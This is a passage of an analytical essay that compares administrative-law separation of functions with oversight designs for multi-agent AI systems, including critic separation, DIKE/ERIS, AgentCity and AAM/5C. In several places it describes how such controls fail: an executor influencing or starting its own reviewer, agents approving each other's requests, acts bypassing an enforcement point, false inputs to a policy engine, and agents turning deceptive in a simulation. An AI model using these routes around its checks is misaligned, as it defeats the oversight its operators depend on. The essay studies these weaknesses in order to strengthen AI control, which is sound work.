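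The rule comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and is now section 554(d) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. With some exceptions, it applies where a statute requires an agency to decide a case on the record after a hearing. The employee who hears the evidence also makes the first or recommended decision, and the rule protects that employee from influence by the people who built the case. Each part of the rule has a fairly exact equivalent in an agent harness.

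| Rule inside the agency | Equivalent in a harness |
|---|---|
| The hearing officer may not discuss disputed facts privately with anyone. All parties must have notice and a chance to take part. | The executor cannot send the critic private messages. Everything the critic receives goes into a record that the others can read. |
| The hearing officer may not work under an investigator or prosecutor. | The agent whose work is under review cannot write the critic's prompt, choose its evidence or decide when to call it. |
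| Investigators and prosecutors may not advise on the decision in that case or a factually related one, except openly as witnesses or counsel. | An agent that worked on the task cannot join the review, and its working notes do not carry over into the critic's context. |
| The rule does not apply to the agency itself or the members of its governing body. | The developer can do any of these things. |

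This parallel explains several things that are puzzling under Madison's theory. The hearing officer and the prosecutor have the same employer and don't need rival ambitions, because the separation works by keeping people who are already committed to one side away from the decision. Anthropic's team kept the generator's working record from its evaluator for a similar reason. A harness may enforce such a rule better than an agency, because code can block a private message, while a statute mostly punishes it afterwards.

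Internal separation protects a decision from subordinates who have taken sides, but does much less to protect it from the agency's leaders, who are exempt. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 557. Initial decisions*, a hearing officer's initial decision becomes the agency's decision if nobody takes it further. But the agency can review it, generally with the same powers as if it were deciding the case for the first time. Its leaders may therefore approve a complaint and later rule on it.

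Katyal (2006), in *Internal Separation of Powers*, proposed using such arrangements to restrain the head as well. He was writing about the American presidency after the September 2001 attacks, when he thought Congress had largely stopped checking it. In a shorter version, *Toward Internal Separation of Powers*, he calls divisions within the executive a "second-best" substitute. He had been lead counsel in a Supreme Court case against the administration he was criticising, so he was not neutral, but his proposals do not depend on that dispute.

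Katyal wants agencies to have overlapping responsibilities, so that the State and Defense Departments, for example, have to convince each other. He wants civil servants to have enough job protection to report wrongdoing. He also praises the State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets employees anywhere in the world send objections to the department's highest levels. He says its users are often promoted rather than punished.

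A harness could easily copy the Dissent Channel by letting the critic send objections to a person without going through the orchestrator. Overlap between agencies would be harder to copy, because two agencies bring different staff, experience and careers to the same question. Two copies of a critic with the same evidence would mostly duplicate each other, so the developer would have to vary the model, the tools or the information.

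The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel both advised the president and settled legal disputes between agencies. Katyal argues that these jobs conflict because nobody wants an adviser who has ruled against him, so the office was too tempted to tell the president what he wanted to hear. He proposes that the office keep its advisory job and that a separate Director of Adjudication settle the disputes.

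Many critics in agent systems both tell the executor how to fix its work and decide whether the fixed version passes. Such a critic may accept a bad solution because it follows the critic's own advice. A developer could test for this by asking a fresh model call that has not seen the advice to judge the same solution, then comparing the two verdicts.

Katyal would still let the president override the Director of Adjudication. He accepts temporary departures from internal checks when the need is great, and hopes the process will at least force the executive to deliberate. A developer has the same power over a critic, and usually needs it because critics make mistakes. But a president who overrides a formal ruling has to answer to Congress, the courts and voters if they find out, whereas a developer may be able to override a critic by changing one line of its prompt, without anyone outside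 the company knowing.

Agent systems usually lack the outside enforcement that agencies have for keeping roles separate. Congress wrote section 554(d), the Federal Trade Commission cannot repeal it, and a company that loses its case can ask a court to enforce it. The developer of an agent system normally writes both the prompts and the rules that keep the roles apart, and can drop those rules at any time unless a customer, a regulator or a court can insist on them and inspect whether the harness follows them.

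## Systems designed as three branches of government

Engineers built most of the systems covered so far to get better output, without modeling them on a government. A few designers, however, invoke the separation of powers and give their components roles that match the three branches. Tracing one decision through each design helps show what this adds to an ordinary role split. The questions are who could stop the decision and whether a prompt, access control or a contract enforces the boundary between roles.

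### DIKE, ERIS and a rewritten sentence

*A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) describes a system that moderates text. The language model that produces the text is the executive. DIKE, named after the Greek goddess of justice, is the legislature and applies standards of acceptable language. ERIS, named after the goddess of discord, is the judiciary and argues against DIKE's decisions in order to protect free expression and cultural differences.

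Chang's example is a statement that immigrants are "flooding into our country" and "stealing jobs", and that more than 500,000 entered illegally last year. Under his procedure, it would go through these steps:

1. DIKE identifies the emotions in the text, here fear, hate and pride, and uses them to place it on a scale of behaviour, for example one with seven levels.
2. DIKE compares that level with a guardrail, the range that the system's administrators accept. The statement falls outside it, so DIKE proposes moving the emotions towards calm and tolerance.
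3. ERIS debates the proposal with DIKE.
4. If they agree, DIKE rewrites the text. If they reach an impasse, human moderators take over.

In the rewritten statement, immigration affects the job market "in complex ways, presenting both challenges and opportunities". The rewrite changes the speaker's claim as well as the tone. ERIS is supposed to catch that kind of overreach, but Chang's example leaves out ERIS's side of the debate.

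ERIS can in principle hold up a rewrite by refusing to agree, but the prompt for each turn sets how contentious both agents should be. The level starts at 90 per cent, and the program divides it by 1.2 before each round until it falls below 10 per cent, which allows 12 rounds. By the end, the prompts instruct both agents to be conciliatory, so their agreement is weak evidence that either had a good argument. The published algorithm also returns only two sets of arguments and has no step that checks whether the agents agree, so it is unclear what would send a case to the human moderators.

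Chang wants the three components to be separate models with separate parameters, which would give them some independence. But prompts determine DIKE and ERIS's stances, and he describes no access control that would hold a text back until ERIS agreed.

DIKE also does much more than legislate. It decides whether a text breaks the standard, defends that decision in the debate and rewrites the text, while the administrators choose the standard. The "executive" has no influence over the text after producing it.

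Chang separates the components partly for a technical reason. Training a model to behave better can damage what it knows, so he leaves the model unchanged and puts the ethical review outside it. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same argument for the same three branches. This would be a good reason to divide the work even if nobody were worried about abuse of power.

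### Voting on contracts in AgentCity

When agents belong to different owners, no single developer can write all their prompts. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes governing such agents through smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain (a public ledger shared by many computers). Agents legislate by writing the contracts, software executes within them, and humans adjudicate.

Suppose some agents want to build a translation service. The decision would go roughly like this:

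1. An agent proposes a way to split the job into tasks, and the proposal needs five sponsors.
2. The agents receive performance data, take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds. They then vote by ranking all the options. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60 per cent must take part.
3. Code checks the winning proposal's budget, the skills it requires, its respect for the separation of branches and the order of its tasks.
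4. A system agent called the Codifier fills in a contract template. Code checks that the contract matches what the agents approved.
5. Agents bid for the tasks, and each winner does its work. It must commit a tamper-evident record before anyone evaluates the result.
6. Software looks for unusual behaviour, verifies the output and applies a final set of rules. It can freeze suspect work without waiting for a person.
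7. A panel of at least five people reviews the case. It can lift the freeze or punish the agent's owner, for example by taking part of a deposit.

The contract chooses between bids by a fixed formula:

score = 0.6 × reputation × skill match + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. If the budget is 100 and an established agent with a reputation of 0.9 and a skill match of 0.8 asks for 80, its score is 0.512. An equally skilled newcomer would have to ask for less than 32 to beat it. The rule is public and applies to everyone, but it favours agents with a good record over cheaper newcomers.

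This design has far more points than Chang's at which someone can stop a decision, and contracts enforce them. Each branch has its own interface to the blockchain, so an agent cannot use its vote to mark a task complete. An agent that ignores its instructions still has to pass the contract's checks to be paid.

But calling execution "software" is misleading, because agents choose how to do the work. The same agents may vote on a task, bid for it and carry it out. An agent could support a plan because the plan suits its skills, then win the contract. A fairness rule limits this by keeping any one agent to about 63 per cent of the tasks when there are at least 15 agents. In Vile's terms, AgentCity separates the functions of legislature and executive without separating the persons. It is stricter about the judges, since nobody with a link to a participating agent may sit on the panel.

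Most of what the agents legislate is also closer to a work order than to a law, because their contracts set out tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds for one project. Humans write the constitution and the rules of procedure, and the agents cannot amend either. The human panel can amend the constitution as well as apply it, whereas courts normally can only apply it.

The check in step 3 blocks unconstitutional legislation only for the properties that the code checks, although Ruan and Zhang say that it makes such legislation impossible. A plan to flood a shop's website with fake reviews could pass all four checks if it had a sensible budget and put its tasks in the right order. A later check might stop the work, but only if somebody had written a suitable rule.

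The system also depends on four "clerk" agents, which register participants, run debates, supply evidence and write contracts. They cannot vote, and contracts limit what they can do. But the clerk that supplies the evidence can influence the vote, much as an orchestrator can influence a critic by choosing what the critic reads. Ruan and Zhang treat the clerks as trusted, and their threat analysis does not cover compromised clerks.

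### Permits for single actions in AAM/5C

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026), chief technology officer of IBM Consulting France, proposes a design called AAM/5C for the computer systems of large organisations such as banks. He cites Chang for the principle of checks and balances, but his design works very differently. Three of its seven layers share the power to act. Language models in layer 4 propose, a policy engine in layer 6 decides, and layer 5 issues permits.

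One of his examples is a newly published security flaw in a bank's payment service:

1. A layer 4 agent proposes isolating the vulnerable part and keeping payments running with fewer functions.
2. A layer 5 agent negotiates the details with the agents responsible for network traffic and servers. If they cannot agree, the plan goes no further.
3. Layer 6 compares the plan with the organisation's signed policies and approves or refuses it. This is ordinary rule-checking code, so the same input always gives the same verdict.
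4. If layer 6 approves, layer 5 issues a digital permit that covers one act for a limited time.
5. An enforcement point, also ordinary code, checks the permit and logs the act. If any check fails, it refuses.
6. The layer that controls the resource carries out the act.

Layers 5 and 6 and the enforcement point can each stop the plan, and access control enforces the boundary because no agent can issue its own permit. In another example, layer 4 wants to change network routing to turn more visitors into customers. Layer 6 refuses, because a policy forbids routing changes while a software deployment is under way, and layer 4 has to find another solution. (For acts that cannot wait for a fresh decision, the model also allows permits in advance for a limited class of acts.)

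The agents have no write access to where the organisation stores its policies. One employee drafts a policy, and two others must approve it with digital signatures. Any change that gives agents more freedom needs both signatures first, but either signatory can restrict the agents immediately and tell the others afterwards.

Requiring more people to permit something new than to forbid it resembles Montesquieu's distinction between resolving and rejecting. Goujon's reason is that a refusal creates no new security risk. That is plausible, but a hasty restriction could still stop customers from making legitimate payments. Goujon proposes monitoring the effect on availability.

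AAM/5C divides authority more clearly than the other two designs, since the agent that plans an act can neither authorise it nor change the rules. Goujon acknowledges that anyone who compromised the layer 6 agent could widen what the system permits, and that an agent that gave layer 6 false information would get "a deterministic and false verdict". Other components must therefore confirm the important facts. Layer 5 confirms some of them, so a compromised layer 5 could distort the decisions it is supposed to follow.

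Goujon's strongest guarantee is that every act the enforcement point admits has a valid permit. This is true by construction, but it does not cover acts that bypass the enforcement point. Several approval rules in coding agents had the same problem. Goujon proposes comparing independent logs to find these bypasses, but acknowledges that this would miss an agent that got a script or a person to act under the script's or person's own identity.

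### Who fills each branch

*Law in Silico* (2025) gives another version of the three branches, in a simulated society where language models make, apply and enforce the law. It is meant for studying legal systems rather than controlling agents. Goujon names his powers by what they do, so the AAM/5C row shows the nearest equivalents.

| | Legislature | Executive | Judiciary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chang** | DIKE, within limits that administrators set | A language model | ERIS, with humans for deadlocks |
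| **AgentCity** | Agents | Software | Humans |
| **AAM/5C** | The people who draft and sign policies | Planning agents and the layers that carry out their plans | A policy engine |
| ***Law in Silico*** | A language model | A language model | A language model |

A language model is thus the executive in one design, a legislator in another and the whole government in a third. Countries also fill their branches in different ways, and some let ministers sit in parliament, so this variation does not by itself defeat the analogy. But countries broadly agree on what a legislature is for, while in these designs "legislation" can mean judging the emotional tone of a paragraph, dividing a job into tasks or signing a security policy. Someone who knows only that a system has a legislature therefore cannot tell what it does or whether it can stop anything.

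The simulated legislature in *Law in Silico* is closer to a real one than AgentCity's. It periodically reviews lawsuits, especially those in which the court found no applicable law, and may create a rule for later cases. However, the simulation's enforcement branch decides the penalties, which is usually a court's role.

Function is a better basis for comparison. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) distinguishes between directing action, regulating it and interpreting the rules. It argues for separating direction from interpretation because an actor that does both can interpret the rules to permit what it has already decided to do.

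This is easy to check without deciding which branch each component represents. AAM/5C satisfies it because the planning agent does not interpret the policies. AgentCity satisfies it for disputes that reach the human panel, provided the conflict-of-interest rule works. Chang's system does worse because DIKE decides that a text needs changing, defends that decision and then changes the text.

In all three control systems, humans write the most general rules, whether as administrators, founders of the agent economy or signatories of a policy. The agents work within those rules and cannot rewrite them. This fits the earlier conclusion that the real legislature of an agent system is usually outside the loop, even where the designer calls a component inside it the legislature.

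### The "Logic Monopoly"

AgentCity grew out of a broader criticism of existing multi-agent frameworks. Ruan (2026) claims in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* that these frameworks let each agent plan, execute and evaluate its own actions. Ruan calls this a "Logic Monopoly" and proposes a separation of powers as the remedy.

The claim fits an ordinary single-agent loop, in which one model decides what to do, does it and reports that it has finished. It also fits OpenCode's Build mode, where the main agent can act without approval. It fits Magentic-One less well because other agents operate the tools, although the Orchestrator makes the plan and decides whether the task is complete.

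It does not fit systems with an enforced reviewer. VeriMAP's executor cannot approve its own work, and Chen and colleagues found that the same outcomes require more participants under Gemini's model review. The idea also already appears in industry guidance. Jing cites Microsoft guidance that recommends several agents where compliance rules call for a boundary, as when one agent prepares a financial transaction and another validates it.

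Frameworks do still allow the monopoly, as Ruan could reply, because a developer can leave the reviewer out. But a general-purpose library has to allow many designs, including bad ones. Jing provides a better argument for Ruan's side by quoting a warning that agents, unlike humans, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Even a framework with a separate reviewer offers no separation if the executor can start its own reviewer and use that reviewer's approval.

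Ruan's evidence shows that agents are vulnerable, but not that merged roles are the cause. He cites a benchmark in which mixed attacks on agents succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time, and a simulated economy in which 31.4 per cent of agents became deceptive during crises. Neither figure comes from a comparison of agents that hold all three powers with agents that divide them among themselves.

The diagnosis also changed within a month. In March, the monopoly belonged to a single agent that both made the plan and carried it out. In April, Ruan and Zhang wrote that it was "not one agent's dominance over others" but the whole agent society's power over planning, execution and evaluation, which outsiders cannot see into. Adjudication in March meant independent verification of results, with appeals to a "Judicial DAO" (an organisation that runs on a blockchain), but in April it belonged to humans.

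The later version of the argument is stronger. Enforcing review does not resolve it, because an outsider may be unable to inspect either the reviewer or the executor. The argument also exposes a real limit of most frameworks, which assume that one organisation owns every agent and can change every rule. Public contracts would let outsiders see which rules applied and who had which task, but not why an agent voted or acted as it did.

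Ruan's working paper has not gone through peer review. He and Zhang both work at the NetX Foundation, which is building the platform he proposes, and his paper gives the platform's digital token a central place in the agent economy. These are reasons to want independent tests, especially of whether the design needs a blockchain. A bank or regulator that everyone trusted could enforce separate permissions, hold deposits and keep a tamper-evident log on ordinary servers. The case for a blockchain is strongest where the owners cannot agree on anyone to do this.

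### What the designers have tested

Chang planned to test his system on hate speech, but GPT-4 and Gemini refused to process it, so he used love letters. GPT-4 rewrote 54 letters in tones ranging from despair to joy, and DIKE learned from the rewrites which emotions go with each tone. On 24 test letters, DIKE's accuracy in classifying tone was 11.3 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4 without this preparation.

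That is a difference of about three letters. The correct answers were the average of ratings from GPT-4, Gemini and five students, so GPT-4's ratings helped set the standard it was tested against. The instructions Chang gave the students mention 12 letters rather than 24. At most, the result supports the first step of the procedure, in which DIKE classifies a text.

Chang also asks whether an adversarial model could reduce the risk of excessive censorship, but he gives no figures for ERIS. He cites other work on debates between models and shows a Wordsworth poem that GPT-4 rewrote to be gloomier or happier. *Integrating Emotional and Linguistic Models for Ethical Compliance in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper on the same components, also presents rewritten letters instead of a separate experiment. Chang reports no case in which ERIS stopped or changed one of DIKE's decisions,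 so the check his framework is named for remains untested.

Goujon reports no measurements, and his book has not been peer reviewed. He labels his performance figures as targets and plans about 14 months of trials, with conditions for stopping early. His cost model is also based on assumptions. He estimates that a system with 500 components would cost €450,222 a year to run. About 60 per cent of that would pay the people who write, audit and maintain the rules, and 7 per cent would pay for running the models. In his most pessimistic scenario, the savings do not cover the cost.

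A fairer test of institutions would keep the model and software fixed and change only the rules of government. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) does this with seven historical institutions and a single agent for comparison. The single agent's success rate ranged from 21.7 to 63.8 per cent depending on the model, so if the model and the institution changed together, their effects would be easy to confuse. But task success measures how well an institution divides work.

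AgentCity's planned experiment comes closer to testing authority. Ruan and Zhang pre-registered it, stating their predictions and what would refute them before collecting results. In the main experiment, 200 simulated agents share a limited pool of resources and work on 250 tasks under one of four conditions: no governance, rules in prompts, rules in contracts, or contracts combined with financial incentives and adjudication. The prompt and contract conditions would allow a direct comparison of influence with enforced limits. Halfway through, the researchers add 15 hostile agents, including five that vote as a bloc.

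The April 2026 paper says that its experiments are still in progress, and no results seem to have appeared by early October. The only completed work it reports is a set of feasibility pilots with five agents and mock contracts. Its discussion nevertheless says "our results suggest" that the design is viable, although its list of limitations correctly describes all the claims as hypotheses.

Even good results would leave important questions unanswered. Fixed rules replace the human judges, so the experiment cannot show whether people would judge carefully. The hostile bloc submits identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge are the easiest kind of collusion to detect. The last condition introduces adjudication and financial incentives together, so their effects would be hard to distinguish. No condition keeps the contracts but gives all three powers to the same participants, which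 is the comparison needed to separate the benefit of dividing powers from that of enforcing rules.
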